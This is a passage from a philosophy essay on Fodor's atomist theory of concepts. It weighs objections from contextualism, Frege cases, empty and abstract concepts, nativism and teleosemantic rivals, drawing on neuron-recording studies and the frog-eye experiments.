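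This seems to give Fodor what he needs. MOTHER and GREEN keep their content, while the concept that a speaker uses the word to convey changes. Pia, for example, might use "green" to convey one ad hoc concept to the photographer and another to the botanist.

It is less clear where MOTHER* gets its content. Kjøll quotes the philosopher Anne Reboul, who sees a tension between atomism and the way relevance theorists describe concepts. *redefining lexical semantics and pragmatics* reports a continuing debate among relevance theorists about what concepts and ad hoc concepts are. If MOTHER* is complex, we should be able to list its parts, and any list will probably resemble the definitions that atomists reject. If it is simple, Fodor's theory requires a law connecting it with the people it applies to, even though the hearer has only just built it.

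An atomist might answer that laws of this kind concern what *would* cause a symbol, so the connection can exist as soon as the hearer is disposed to apply MOTHER* to nurturing people. But she has this disposition because of the assumptions she used to build the concept. *Context as Relevance-Driven Abduction and Charitable Satisficing* explains that relevance theorists define context psychologically, as the subset of the hearer's assumptions about the world that she uses to interpret what she hears. Someone who associates mothers mainly with strict discipline could hear the same remark about Jane and build a concept that applies to different people.

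Relevance theory may therefore keep encoded concepts neutral by giving them a smaller role in thought. If speakers usually convey ad hoc concepts, the neutral concept MOTHER is often only a starting point, and the concept in the hearer's conclusion depends on the occasion and her beliefs.

### Two concepts of a doorknob

Kamil Lemanek argues that atomism creates a kind of polysemy of its own, even for words that don't seem to have more than one meaning. He starts from an observation of Fodor's. Most people's concept RED SQUARE has RED and SQUARE as parts. But someone could also have a simple symbol, REDSQUARE, that is locked to the same things. She might acquire it by learning that red squares look like *those*, without having either RED or SQUARE. Lemanek calls a simple concept of this kind a correlate of the complex one. The phrase "red square" visibly has two parts, so he assumes that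 it expresses only the complex concept. Compound words cause the trouble:

1. Fodor says that words without meaningful parts express simple concepts. This would be a pointless restriction if compounds always did too, so some of them, perhaps including "doorknob", must express complex concepts.
2. A child can learn to recognise doorknobs before she has the more general concept KNOB. Her concept of doorknobs must then be the simple correlate.
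3. When she acquires KNOB, she can also build the complex concept out of DOOR and KNOB, and she needn't lose the simple one.
4. So the word "doorknob" can express either of two concepts that refer to the same things.

Fodor and Lepore accept that a word like "lamb" is polysemous, because it expresses a concept of the animal and a concept of its meat, and people can see how the two are related. Lemanek argues that "doorknob" also meets their standard, since its two concepts have the same reference, even though nobody thinks the word is ambiguous.

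He also thinks atomists can't give a good account of how people communicate with such words. Suppose one person has only the complex concept of breakfast and another has only the simple one, and they talk about what they ate this morning. If communication requires them to share a concept, they have failed to communicate, although nothing will ever go wrong as a result. If it requires them to share only a content, they have succeeded, but then the structure of concepts doesn't matter to communication. Fodor, however, relied on structure to distinguish WATER from H2O.

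The atomist can accept the second option. Structure may affect how people think without affecting whether they understand one another. Someone who has built the complex concept of a doorknob can infer from its parts that a doorknob is a knob, whereas a child with only the simple concept has to learn this separately. The two can still understand each other when one says that the doorknob is loose.

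There may also be fewer of these words than Lemanek suggests. By Fodor's own principle, a complex concept gets its content from its parts. But a sunset meal during Ramadan breaks a fast and isn't breakfast, and a laptop isn't the top of a lap. So BREAKFAST and LAPTOP are probably simple concepts for everybody, even though the words are compounds. Carston gives other examples of words whose meanings don't come from their parts, such as "transmission" for a car's gearbox.

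Lemanek's argument makes it harder for atomists to say that people share concepts as well as contents, but it doesn't support the contextualist. A sentence about doorknobs has the same truth conditions whichever of the two concepts it expresses, while the truth of Pia's sentence seems to depend on who she is talking to.

### Is any concept ever the same twice?

Relevance theorists think that people modify stable concepts to suit the occasion. Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggest that these stable concepts might not exist. They propose that people construct every concept anew each time they use it, from cues that interact with their physical, social and linguistic surroundings. If so, no idea is ever the same twice, all words are infinitely polysemous, and communication is never better than "good enough".

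This extends an older use of the term. Athanasopoulos traces the framework to the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's 1983 work on categories that people form to achieve a goal. For example, a diner who wants to hide from someone entering a restaurant might form the category of things that cover the whole face, which includes a menu but not a fork. According to the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, Casasanto and Lupyan also apply the term to ordinary categories, because people represent these differently on different occasions too.

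Good evidence supports that last claim. *Are Sensory-Motor Relationships Encoded ad hoc or by Default?* describes an experiment in which people read sentences about a man who either lifted or tuned a piano. "Something heavy" was the better cue for remembering the sentence about lifting, and "something with a nice sound" was better for the one about tuning. The context evidently affected which facts about pianos came to mind.

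But both sentences are about pianos, and people who think about a piano's weight in one case and its sound in the other are still thinking about the same kind of instrument, so this experiment doesn't show a change in reference. An atomist can agree that almost certainly nobody has the same concept twice if a concept is everything active in the mind when someone thinks about a piano. The evidence leaves open whether the concept changes if it is only whatever makes the thought about pianos.

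Casasanto and Lupyan explain the apparent stability of concepts by what their different uses have in common. Casasanto has since added that the contexts in which people use their minds can be stable, and that what depends on them is then stable too. That could explain why Maya thinks about dogs in much the same way from day to day, but not what makes Monday's thought and Tuesday's both thoughts about *dogs*. If the answer is that the two thoughts have similar contents, we can still ask, as Fodor asked holists, what makes the contents similar.

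Hernández-Conde, in *Articulating Context-Dependence*, considers the lack of a worked-out theory of concepts the proposal's main weakness. In *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework* (2017), he suggests distinguishing two notions of a concept, which correspond to stages in its life. The first applies to what people keep in memory, and the second to what they construct from it in a context. Most researchers seem to have the first in mind when they define the word. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a 2024 glossary compiled by specialists in several fields, defines concepts as "relatively stable (but not static)" units of knowledge in long-term memory, and 98% of those who voted endorsed the definition. This suggests that part of the disagreement with Casasanto and Lupyan is about which stage to call a concept, though a vote doesn't refute their view.

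An atomist can't simply adopt the stable half of this distinction. A unit of knowledge about pianos contains beliefs and changes as a person learns more about pianos, whereas Fodor's PIANO is a symbol to which such knowledge is attached.

### Context without holism

Contextualism and holism seem to fit together naturally, since on both views meaning depends on something that atomists leave out. Contextualists and holists also face the same objections about disagreement and communication.

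Kawczyński thinks the resemblance is misleading, because neither view implies the other. Global holism, one of two kinds of holism he distinguishes, concerns a whole language. It could be true even if every word meant the same thing on every occasion, just as a rook has the same powers in every game of chess. Conversely, what "green" contributes could depend on a speaker's purpose without depending on the meaning of "Tuesday".

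Local holism concerns the words in a single sentence or utterance and is closer to contextualism. On this view, the meaning of "cut" in "cut the grass" depends on "grass". But the words in Pia's sentence are the same both times, so their effects on one another can't explain the difference either.

The relevance theorists' definition of context is another possible link between contextualism and holism. If context consists of a hearer's assumptions, then content that varies with context also varies with belief. But the hearer uses only some of her assumptions on any one occasion, whereas the holist thinks all of them matter all the time. So an atomist who has refuted holism still has to answer the contextualist about the leaves.

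### Neurons that recognise Jackie Chan

Recordings from the human brain can show directly whether at least one part of a mental representation stays the same across contexts. Neurons in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, often respond differently when the rat's surroundings or task changes. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this also happens in people, using recordings from nine epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures.

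The researchers showed the patients more than 100 pictures of familiar people and places, and looked for neurons that responded to particular ones. For each session they chose two of these people or places and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, set at Christmas, the narrator meets the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls, and Chan compliments the narrator's shirt. Another story puts Chan in a quite different setting. The patients learned all four stories and then retold each one after seeing a picture that represented when it took place. They repeated this 10 to 15 times.

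Over 21 sessions, the electrodes picked up 737 units in the hippocampus and the amygdala. A unit is either a single neuron or a few whose signals the researchers couldn't separate. While the patients were learning the stories, 33 units responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. Only one of these 33 responded differently to the two stories about the person or place it responded to more. The researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 during retelling, and none of the 22 responded differently to the two stories. Of the 704 units that had not responded to either person or place, none responded differently to the stories during learning.

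A test can fail to find a difference because it is too weak, so Rey and colleagues also ran a test for equivalence. It showed that responses to the two stories were statistically the same in at least 95% of cases. They then used the activity of all the units to predict what the patient was seeing. The predictions were right 84% of the time about the person or place but 46% of the time about the story, when guessing would be right 50% of the time for either.

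During learning, the patients saw the same picture of a person in both stories, which might explain why the responses matched. But the results were similar during retelling, when the patients saw no picture of the person. The people and places were all familiar, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with new ones.

A larger study found more influence from context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. On each trial the patient read one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", and then saw two pictures and chose the one that best answered it. The numbers of neurons that responded to the picture, the question or both were as follows:

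| Effect on the neuron's response | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Differed between pictures | 597 |
| Differed between pictures, and also between questions | 73 of the 597 |
| Differed between questions | 200 |
| Depended on a particular combination of picture and question | 50 |

One neuron responded to a picture of a biscuit whatever question the patient was asked. Another responded to a picture of a hamburger, but more strongly when the patient had to say which item they had last seen in real life. In the hippocampus, the question affected about a fifth of the neurons that distinguished pictures.

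The two studies may differ because they used different kinds of context. Rey's patients could recognise Jackie Chan without thinking about the waterfalls, whereas Bausch's patients needed the question to know what to do with the pictures. Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, also report changes between tasks. Together, these results support at most the conclusion that many neurons for particular people and things respond in much the same way across contexts, while the activity of others reflects the context.

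Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, the senior researcher on the 2025 study, suggests in an account from the Hospital del Mar Research Institute that people can form more abstract thoughts because they don't have to think of each concept within a specific context. He also suggests that this may be one of the foundations of human intelligence.

This hypothesis about intelligence doesn't answer the contextualist, because the recordings concern the vehicle of a representation, and the same vehicle can have different contents. The word "green" has the same five letters when Pia talks to the photographer and when she talks to the botanist. If she had a neuron that fired identically in both conversations, Travis could say that it was like the word. A vehicle can also change while its content stays the same, as when a word is printed in a different typeface. So the neuron that responded more strongly to the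 hamburger for one question might still have represented a hamburger every time.

The results have more weight for someone who already accepts informational semantics, because Rey and colleagues found a causal connection between a person and a pattern of firing, and the story didn't disturb that connection. But contextualists deny that such a connection is enough to determine content, and measuring it more precisely won't settle that disagreement.

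The people in the stories are also an easy case for the atomist. Whether someone is Jackie Chan doesn't depend on who is asking, or on whether he is standing by a waterfall. A harder test would use a general concept such as GREEN, with objects like the painted leaves that count as green for one purpose and not for another. Even then, a neuron that responded to the leaves on both occasions might represent how they look, which is the same each time, while other neurons represent whether their look is what matters. The experimenters would need a theory of content to decide whether the neuron meant *green*.

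## Concepts for which reference is too little or missing

Cicero was a Roman orator whom English writers once called Tully. CICERO and TULLY refer to the same man, so on Fodor's view they have the same content. Yet a student can have both concepts and believe that Cicero was an orator without believing that Tully was.

Examples like this, which philosophers call Frege cases, suggest that a concept's reference can be definite and still leave out something that psychology needs. Concepts such as UNICORN and NOT raise a different problem, because it is hard to find anything in the world that could cause them the way dogs cause DOG.

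### Two symbols for one man

Prosser (2001), in *The Dynamics and Communication of Concepts*, starts from Christopher Peacocke's test, by which two concepts are distinct if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. For example, replacing one use of CICERO with TULLY turns the uninformative thought that Cicero is Cicero into the thought that Cicero is Tully, which might be informative. CICERO and TULLY are therefore different concepts, and so are WATER and H2O.

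Fodor agrees, but here too he thinks the difference lies in the form of the mental symbols. Unlike WATER and H2O, CICERO and TULLY have no parts that distinguish them, so they must simply be two symbols, like two file cards made by mistake for the same customer. The student has associated "orator" with one symbol but not the other.

Frege would say that the concepts differ in sense. Fodor objects that senses are abstract, and that a person might grasp the same one in several ways, just as she can use one drawing of a triangle to think about different things. She could then have two ways of thinking about Cicero but only one sense. Fodor says a Fregean can rule this out only by stipulating that there is only one way to grasp each sense.

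Stainton and Viger reply that a Fregean doesn't need to prevent it. They imagine Juan, a patriotic Uruguayan who speaks English and Spanish. He is slightly more inclined to conclude that Latin philosophers were gifted when he thinks of Cicero by the Spanish name "Cicerón". The two names have the same sense, even for Juan, and Frege attributed differences of this kind to what he called tone or colouring. This is a fair defence of senses. But Stainton and Viger accept that it gives Fodor much of what he wanted, because something in Juan's head distinguishes two ways of thinking about one man.

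Molder (1999), in *Informational Atomism versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts*, doubts that form alone can explain why it is informative that Cicero is Tully. If a brain stored CICERO in two places but treated the copies as one symbol, there would be nothing to discover, so Fodor needs differences in form that affect thinking. Before a student learns that Cicero is Tully, a search for what she believes under CICERO doesn't find what she believes under TULLY, and afterwards it does, which explains a good deal of why the identity is informative. Rupert, in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, also defends a solution he calls "quasi-syntactic".

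Atomists don't have to reduce content to reference, however. Prosser defends concepts that have no parts and don't depend on other concepts, but he keeps modes of presentation as components of thoughts. He individuates a person's concepts by episodes of referring, during which it is obvious to her that she is still thinking about the same thing. The student has one episode for Cicero and another for Tully, so on this view the two concepts can differ in content even though they refer to the same man. A naturalist would still have to say, without mentioning content, what makes it obvious to someone that she is thinking about the same thing, and a causal connection with Cicero doesn't explain that.

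### What Oedipus wanted

Frege cases also cause trouble for psychological laws. In the Greek story, Oedipus wants to avoid marrying his mother but marries Jocasta, not knowing that she is his mother. Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, consider a law along these lines:

**If a person wants something to be the case and believes she can bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will try to bring it about.**

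If only reference matters, then in wanting not to marry his mother, Oedipus wanted not to marry Jocasta. He believed he could avoid it, but he married her. So the law that people do what they want to do and believe they can do seems to be false.

Jacob uses a less dramatic example to present Fodor with a dilemma. Suppose Oedipus drinks from a mug because he believes that it contains water. He doesn't believe that it contains H2O, since he lacks that concept, although on Fodor's view the two beliefs would have the same content. If they differ only in form, Jacob argues, form is what explains behaviour and content becomes irrelevant. Fodor's position would then hardly differ from that of Stephen Stich, who thought psychology should mention only the form of mental symbols. Fodor takes the alternative, which is to treat Frege cases as exceptions to psychological laws, but Jacob says this amounts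 to calling Oedipus irrational when he only lacked a piece of knowledge.

The first half of the dilemma is too strong. If a chemist wants H2O and Maya wants water, they may reach for the same glass. Their desires differ in form, but their shared content explains what their actions have in common. Differences in form explain why people whose mental states have the same content sometimes act differently. But if psychological laws must include form as well as content, Fodor again needs an account of what makes two people's symbols the same.

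Jacob's other point isn't decisive either, because an exception needn't involve any defect. Watered seeds sprout, other things being equal, but a seed in frozen soil is an exception even though there may be nothing wrong with it. Fodor needs an independent reason for treating Oedipus as an exception, since anybody could save any law by calling the counterexamples exceptions.

In *The Elm and the Expert*, he based his reason on a principle about agents. Normally, he said, a person would act no differently if she knew everything that God knows. He derived this from three premises:

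1. Nobody can choose one thing over another unless she believes that she would still prefer it if she knew all the facts.
2. An action succeeds only by accident unless the beliefs behind it are true.
3. No psychology can treat the normal success of rational actions as an accident.

Aydede and Robbins object that "normally" is ambiguous. If it means "usually", the principle is plausible but doesn't exclude Oedipus, since he made two mistakes about who people were but presumably got such things right the rest of the time. Fodor could instead mean that a person acts normally on a particular occasion only if she knows the relevant facts at the time. This reading does exclude Oedipus when he marries Jocasta, but without a separate argument it excludes him just because he is a Frege case.

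They don't think the three premises supply that argument, and the first premise is false as stated. Suppose Maya takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. She is rational to take it, even though she thinks she would probably leave it at home if she knew all the facts.

Fodor also says that cases like Oedipus's are rare, since practical reasoning would be useless if people regularly failed to recognise that two of their concepts referred to the same thing. Brook and Stainton complain that he doesn't say what keeps them rare. He notes that what looks like a dollar bill nearly always is one because the police stop counterfeiters, but he names nothing comparable for concepts. The only candidate Brook and Stainton can think of is natural selection, and they doubt that it counts as a mechanism in the same sense.

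Disasters like Oedipus's may well be rare, but people discover identities all the time and act on what they learn. A reader who loves Ruth Rendell's crime novels finds out that Barbara Vine is Ruth Rendell and buys Vine's books as well. If the contents of her concepts are just their referents, what she found out has the same content as the thought that Rendell is Rendell, which she already believed. Fodor can describe the change as a new link between two symbols, and this is probably part of what happened. But such discoveries are too common for him to treat as exceptions, so psychology seems to need something besides reference, whether that is form or a finer sort of content.

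### Widows, bachelors and Tuesdays

Since Fodor thinks that BACHELOR has no parts, he needs a law that bachelors cause BACHELOR. Jacob doubts that such a law exists. He accepts that meeting a bachelor can make someone think BACHELOR, but denies that the man has this effect *because* he is a bachelor.

His argument concerns Xantippe, the wife of Socrates:

1. Xantippe became a widow at the instant Socrates died, however far away she was.
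2. No causal influence can travel faster than light.
3. So his death didn't cause her to become a widow. His dying and her becoming a widow were one event under two descriptions.
4. Being a widow is likewise not the sort of property that can cause anything, including the thought WIDOW in somebody's head.

The philosopher Peter Geach called changes like Xantippe's "mere Cambridge changes". According to Jacob, people think WIDOW because they draw a conclusion from two beliefs, that Socrates is dead and that Xantippe was his wife.

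Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, which concerns how Xantippe became a widow, not what happened afterwards. Fodor can also say that the inference Jacob describes is a sustaining mechanism, like the astronomer's telescope. Deaths and weddings leave bodies, witnesses and records, which allow WIDOW to respond to widows in a wide range of circumstances, and perhaps that is all Fodor means by a law.

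Fodor can't count everything as lawlike, as one of his own examples shows. A particle anywhere in the universe is an "H-particle" whenever a certain dime in Fodor's pocket is heads up, so he could stop every particle from being an H-particle by turning over the dime. No law of nature concerns H-particles, so Fodor has to say how bachelors are different. The natural answer is that people treat a man differently if he is a bachelor. A registrar will let him marry, for instance, but she does so because she already has thoughts about who is married. Maya can depend on registrars for her concept BACHELOR, as she depends on botanists for ELM. But the first people to think about marriage had no registrars to depend on and nothing like elms to respond to.

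TUESDAY is even harder, because a Tuesday needn't look or feel different from a Wednesday, and it is a Tuesday only because of a convention for counting days. Fodor holds that Tuesdays necessarily come before Wednesdays, but not because of any connection in meaning between TUESDAY and WEDNESDAY. As Jacob points out, this commits him to treating being a Tuesday as a property whose instances could cause TUESDAY by a natural law.

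Jacob would rather exclude concepts like these from informational semantics. In his view, a person gets BACHELOR and TUESDAY by knowing a language and how its words are related in meaning. He accepts the consequence that there are some analytic truths. Fodor would warn that if some inferences constitute meaning, nothing stops the rest from doing so. Jacob's proposal suggests a partial answer, that inferences matter only where no law is available. This protects DOG but leaves open which inferences about bachelors matter. Legal concepts have an advantage here, because a statute can specify who counts as married.

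### Unicorns, a missing planet and "not"

Unicorns do not exist, so they have never caused anyone to think UNICORN. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several replies. One is that causal theories offer only sufficient conditions for content, and UNICORN gets its content in some other way. The encyclopedia calls this ad hoc, since unicorns would be ordinary physical things if they existed. Another reply is that it could be a law that unicorns cause UNICORN even though there are none.

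That second reply doesn't work for Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Laws connect properties, and Vulcan was supposed to be an individual. The same problem arises for Cicero, who did exist, because no law of nature is about him. Fodor might say that there is a property of being Cicero, which only one man has ever had, and a property of being Vulcan, which nothing has. But the astronomers would have thought VULCAN in response to any planet with the right orbit, so it is unclear what would connect their concept with being Vulcan in particular.

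It seems more promising to say that such concepts have parts. UNICORN might consist of symbols for a horse and a horn, and VULCAN might mean *the planet that disturbs Mercury's orbit*. Each part could get its content from a law, and UNICORN and VULCAN would differ in content, as they should. Since Fodor claims only that *most* word-sized concepts lack parts, he can allow some exceptions. It would be odd, though, if a concept's structure depended on whether the thing existed. Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and later proposed Vulcan by similar reasoning. His two concepts presumably had the same kind of structure, though only Neptune existed. So NEPTUNE probably had parts at first too, and could have become a simple symbol only later, perhaps after astronomers saw the planet.

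PLUS and NOT stand for functions, which are abstract and cause nothing. According to the encyclopedia, causal theorists usually accept that such concepts get their content in another way, perhaps from their role in inference. Molder similarly suggests that some terms in logic, mathematics and physics get their content from the definitions that introduce them.

This is sensible, but it brings back the problem of deciding which inferences count. Most logicians accept the inference from "not not-P" to "P". Intuitionists, who think that mathematical truth requires proof, reject it. If this inference helps to constitute the content of NOT, intuitionists have a different concept from everybody else's, and content isn't neutral between rival beliefs about logic. If it doesn't, somebody has to explain how it differs from the inferences that do. Fodor pressed this question against molecularists, and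 he faces it here as well, though only for a small group of concepts.

### Colours, weights and witches

Some philosophers think that nothing in the world is really coloured. If they are right, there are no red things to cause anyone to think RED. Yet people apply RED very consistently, in response to surfaces that reflect light in certain ways. As the encyclopedia explains, Angela Mendelovici (2013) calls this reliable misrepresentation, in which a person is always wrong in the same way. This is a problem for causal theories, which separate a core of correct uses from the mistakes, because here every use is a mistake.

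Mendelovici's argument requires only that reliable misrepresentation be possible, so she doesn't need to show that colours are unreal. Her example is a concept that means *intrinsically heavy*. Nothing is intrinsically heavy, since an object's weight depends on where it is. But someone on Earth could apply the concept consistently to the same objects, and might then infer that a boulder would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. The inference is mistaken but reasonable, and Mendelovici thinks we can explain it only if the concept represents a property that the boulder doesn't have. She also objects that a theory of content shouldn't commit anyone to believing in colours.

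An atomist can answer the example about weight by separating the person's concept from her beliefs. Her concept refers to weight, and she falsely believes that weight is the same everywhere. This explains her mistake about the Moon just as well. Dalton made the same kind of mistake about atoms. RED might likewise refer to some way of reflecting light, which people wrongly imagine to be a simple quality spread over surfaces.

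The same answer gives the wrong result for WITCH. Suppose seventeenth-century villagers consistently apply WITCH to solitary old women who quarrel with their neighbours. If WITCH refers to whatever property reliably causes it, it refers to being a woman of that kind, and the villagers are right that there are witches. But almost everyone would say that they were wrong every time. So Fodor needs a way to distinguish a false belief about a real property, like Dalton's, from a belief that leaves a concept with nothing to refer to. The villagers might have stopped using WITCH if they had been convinced that nobody had magical powers, whereas chemists kept ATOM after learning that atoms have parts. But this difference concerns what people would *infer*, and atomists don't want inferences to determine content.

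### Doorknobs and innate ideas

Atomism also seems to imply that people are born with nearly all their concepts. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor described learning a concept as forming a hypothesis and testing it against experience. A child learning what doorknobs are might test the hypothesis that a doorknob is a knob on a door. But if DOORKNOB is simple, she can't build it from other concepts, so she would need DOORKNOB itself to state the hypothesis. Fodor held that most word-sized concepts are simple, so he concluded that they must be innate, a view critics called "mad dog nativism".

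Fodor gave up his nativism about concepts in *Concepts*. Cowie says in *Mad Dog Nativism* that his arguments against learning concepts from experience were still unanswered when he did, though she thinks nativism is false. His new position was that acquiring a concept is just getting locked to a property, which doesn't involve testing hypotheses. In an example from Stainton and Viger, Plato's brain might have been able to produce the same pattern of activity that means *carburettor* in a modern mechanic. But Plato didn't have the concept CARBURETTOR, because there were no carburettors for the pattern to lock to. On this view, the pattern and the mechanism that links patterns to properties are innate, while the content comes from experience.

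Stainton and Viger doubt that Fodor can explain how locking begins. If one encounter with a doorknob triggers DOORKNOB, the child was already disposed to respond to doorknobs, so the concept seems to have been innate. If she gets locked to doorknobs by repeatedly applying DOORKNOB to them, she needs the concept the first time she applies it. A third possibility is that doorknobs repeatedly activate a pattern that has no content until it is locked to them. Stainton and Viger object that a pattern can work as a symbol only in a system where other symbols already have content, so acquiring one concept requires having others. This third possibility still seems workable, because an atomist can accept, as with DEMOCRACY, that a child needs some other concepts first but no *particular* ones.

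Fodor's old account easily explained why children get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from pickles. On his new account, getting the concept doesn't involve evidence, so this needs another explanation. Stainton and Viger compare getting a concept with getting an antibody. A person can acquire an antibody to a bacterium by catching the infection, but also from her mother's milk or an injection, whereas it is hard to imagine her getting DOORKNOB from an injection.

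Fodor answers that doorknobs share an effect on us rather than a shape or material. On his view, being a doorknob is having the property that minds like ours lock to after experience with typical doorknobs, so it is no coincidence that this experience gives people the concept DOORKNOB. Gold and viruses are different, because what makes something gold has to do with its effects on other things, not on human minds.

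Fodor assumed that a concept must come either from a rational process, such as testing a hypothesis, or from brute causation. In *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, Antony (2020) argues for a third kind of process, which she calls "intelligible-causal".

Fodor's answer looks circular, since it explains being a doorknob by referring to typical doorknobs. He can avoid this by listing the features of typical doorknobs, such as being round, fitting in a hand and sticking out from a door. Being a doorknob is then having the property that minds like ours lock to after seeing things with those features. This account no longer mentions doorknobs, but it assumes there is already a fact about which property people lock to. Someone who has seen many doorknobs may also respond to drawer handles and chocolate replicas, and Fodor still needs asymmetric dependence to explain why these responses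 are mistakes.

If Fodor can explain those mistakes, one person can be wrong about what is a doorknob when her response differs from most people's. It is less clear how everybody could be wrong. That may be acceptable for doorknobs, because if people everywhere responded to drawer handles as they do to doorknobs, even after a close look, perhaps there would be no further fact for them to miss. The villagers' agreement about who was a witch, however, didn't make them right. So Fodor can't treat WITCH like DOORKNOB, although both concepts could have come from experience with typical examples.

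## Other ways to fix content, and whether they do better

The cases of doorknobs, witches and foxes at dusk all require Fodor to say which causes of a symbol determine its content, without mentioning what the symbol means. Biologists do something similar when they say what a part of the body is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, and a damaged heart that can't pump still has that function. Teleosemantic theories base content on functions of this kind, and they treat a false belief as something like a malfunction.

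Most teleosemanticists define functions by their history rather than by a designer's intentions, because intentions already have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes an influential definition by the philosopher Karen Neander. Roughly, a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for it. Other theorists also count learning as a kind of selection, because people didn't evolve to think about things like doorknobs.

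### A frog and a pellet

Philosophers usually test these theories against the example of a frog. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will starve among food that doesn't move but will leap at almost any small thing that moves like an insect. The researchers recorded signals from single optic nerve fibres while using magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog.

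One group of fibres responded to small dark objects but not to a long straight edge. They did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

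Suppose that a frog snaps at a passing pellet. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what its internal signal represents:

| Content of the signal | Frog snaps at a fly | At an edible beetle | At a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| Frog food | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |

### What feeds the frog and what its eye detects

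The American philosopher Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. Her reasoning about the frog goes roughly like this:

1. The consumer is the mechanism that makes the frog shoot out its tongue.
2. Natural selection favoured this mechanism because it fed the frog's ancestors.
3. It fed them only when there was food where the signal made them snap.
4. So the signal means that there is frog food there now.

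The frog's response to the pellet is therefore a mistake. Millikan has a good answer to the distality problem, because patterns of light on the retina don't feed frogs. Her theory also allows for a lot of error. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn one another, and nearby beavers dive. The splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, provided that diving has saved enough beavers. On Dretske's original theory, a signal couldn't carry the information that there was danger unless danger was certain given the signal.

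The theory risks making contents too specific. A fly with a fatal infection doesn't help a frog, and neither does a healthy fly with a crow standing next to it, so perhaps the frog's signal means *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan replies that the eye can't have the function of signalling all this, because the light that reaches it carries no information about infections or crows. But the light carries information about nutrition only in the sense that small dark moving things are usually nutritious. They are usually uninfected too, so it isn't clear that her reply can exclude *uninfected* from the content without also excluding *food*.

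Neander fixes the signal's content by looking at the mechanism that produces it. Natural selection can favour eyes for responding to something only if they did respond to it. Frogs' eyes respond to size, darkness and movement, but have never responded to nutritional value. On her theory, the signal therefore means something like *small dark moving thing*, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misperceived it. Her theory still allows for mistakes, as when some frogs with brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own legs.

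She deals with retinal patterns by adding a second condition. Frogs' eyes respond to the light from a fly as a means of responding to the fly, not the other way round, so the signal represents the fly's visible features rather than the light. This resembles Fodor's asymmetric dependence, but it concerns why selection favoured a mechanism, not what would happen if a law failed. Some critics doubt that the condition fits the rest of her theory. Peter Schulte thinks it does, but he argues that it yields the wrong contents in some cases of smell and proposes a revised version.

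Paul Pietroski invented a case in which Millikan's and Neander's theories give different answers. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation makes some of them respond to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour. On Millikan's theory, the inner state that red produces in the kimu means that a place is free of snorf, because avoiding snorf is why climbing helped them, while on Neander's it means *red*. Pietroski points out that the kimu would run happily into a crowd of snorf if somebody planted a red flag there. Millikan accepts this result, saying that what a state represents needn't be what causes it.

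### Worms made of cardboard

The neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert tested toads by moving black cardboard shapes past them and counting their attempts to catch the shapes. The toads tried to catch longer strips more often, up to a limit, when the strips moved lengthwise, as a worm does, but less often when the strips moved broadside.

*Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* describes neurons in the toad's midbrain that respond best to wormlike objects and fire before the toad turns towards its prey. After damage to a neighbouring region that normally inhibits these neurons, both they and the toads stopped distinguishing the two kinds of strip.

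Later research also showed that the fibres in the frog's optic nerve are less selective than the name "bug perceivers" suggests. No type of retinal cell responds only to prey, and the brain has to combine the output of several types to distinguish prey from other things. So *small dark moving thing* is too crude, at least for toads, whose signal depends on how an object's shape relates to its direction of movement.

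This kind of detail fits Neander's theory. According to *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her 2017 book, she holds that a perceptual state must normally be sensitive to what it represents, and that the brain must be able to extract visual content from what the retinas supply. A cardboard strip has all the features that a toad's brain extracts.

But Millikan can accept all the recordings of which features trigger the signal, because she denies that its content has to be whatever triggers it. The same question arises in Ewert's conditioning experiments, where toads that repeatedly received mealworms from an experimenter's hand began to treat the moving hand as prey. If learning can create functions, Millikan might say that the signal now correctly indicates food whenever the hand has a mealworm in it. Neander would have to decide whether learning had given the toad's visual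 system a new function or had interfered with the old one, and she couldn't settle that with more recordings.

### Properties that always go together

Fodor objected in 1990 that selection can't make content determinate:

1. Suppose that, where frogs live, all flies and only flies are small, dark and moving.
2. Then snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things have the same effect on a frog's survival.
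3. So selection gives no reason to say that the eye's function is to detect one and not the other.
4. So if content depends on function, it depends on how somebody chooses to describe the function, and that isn't a naturalistic account of content.

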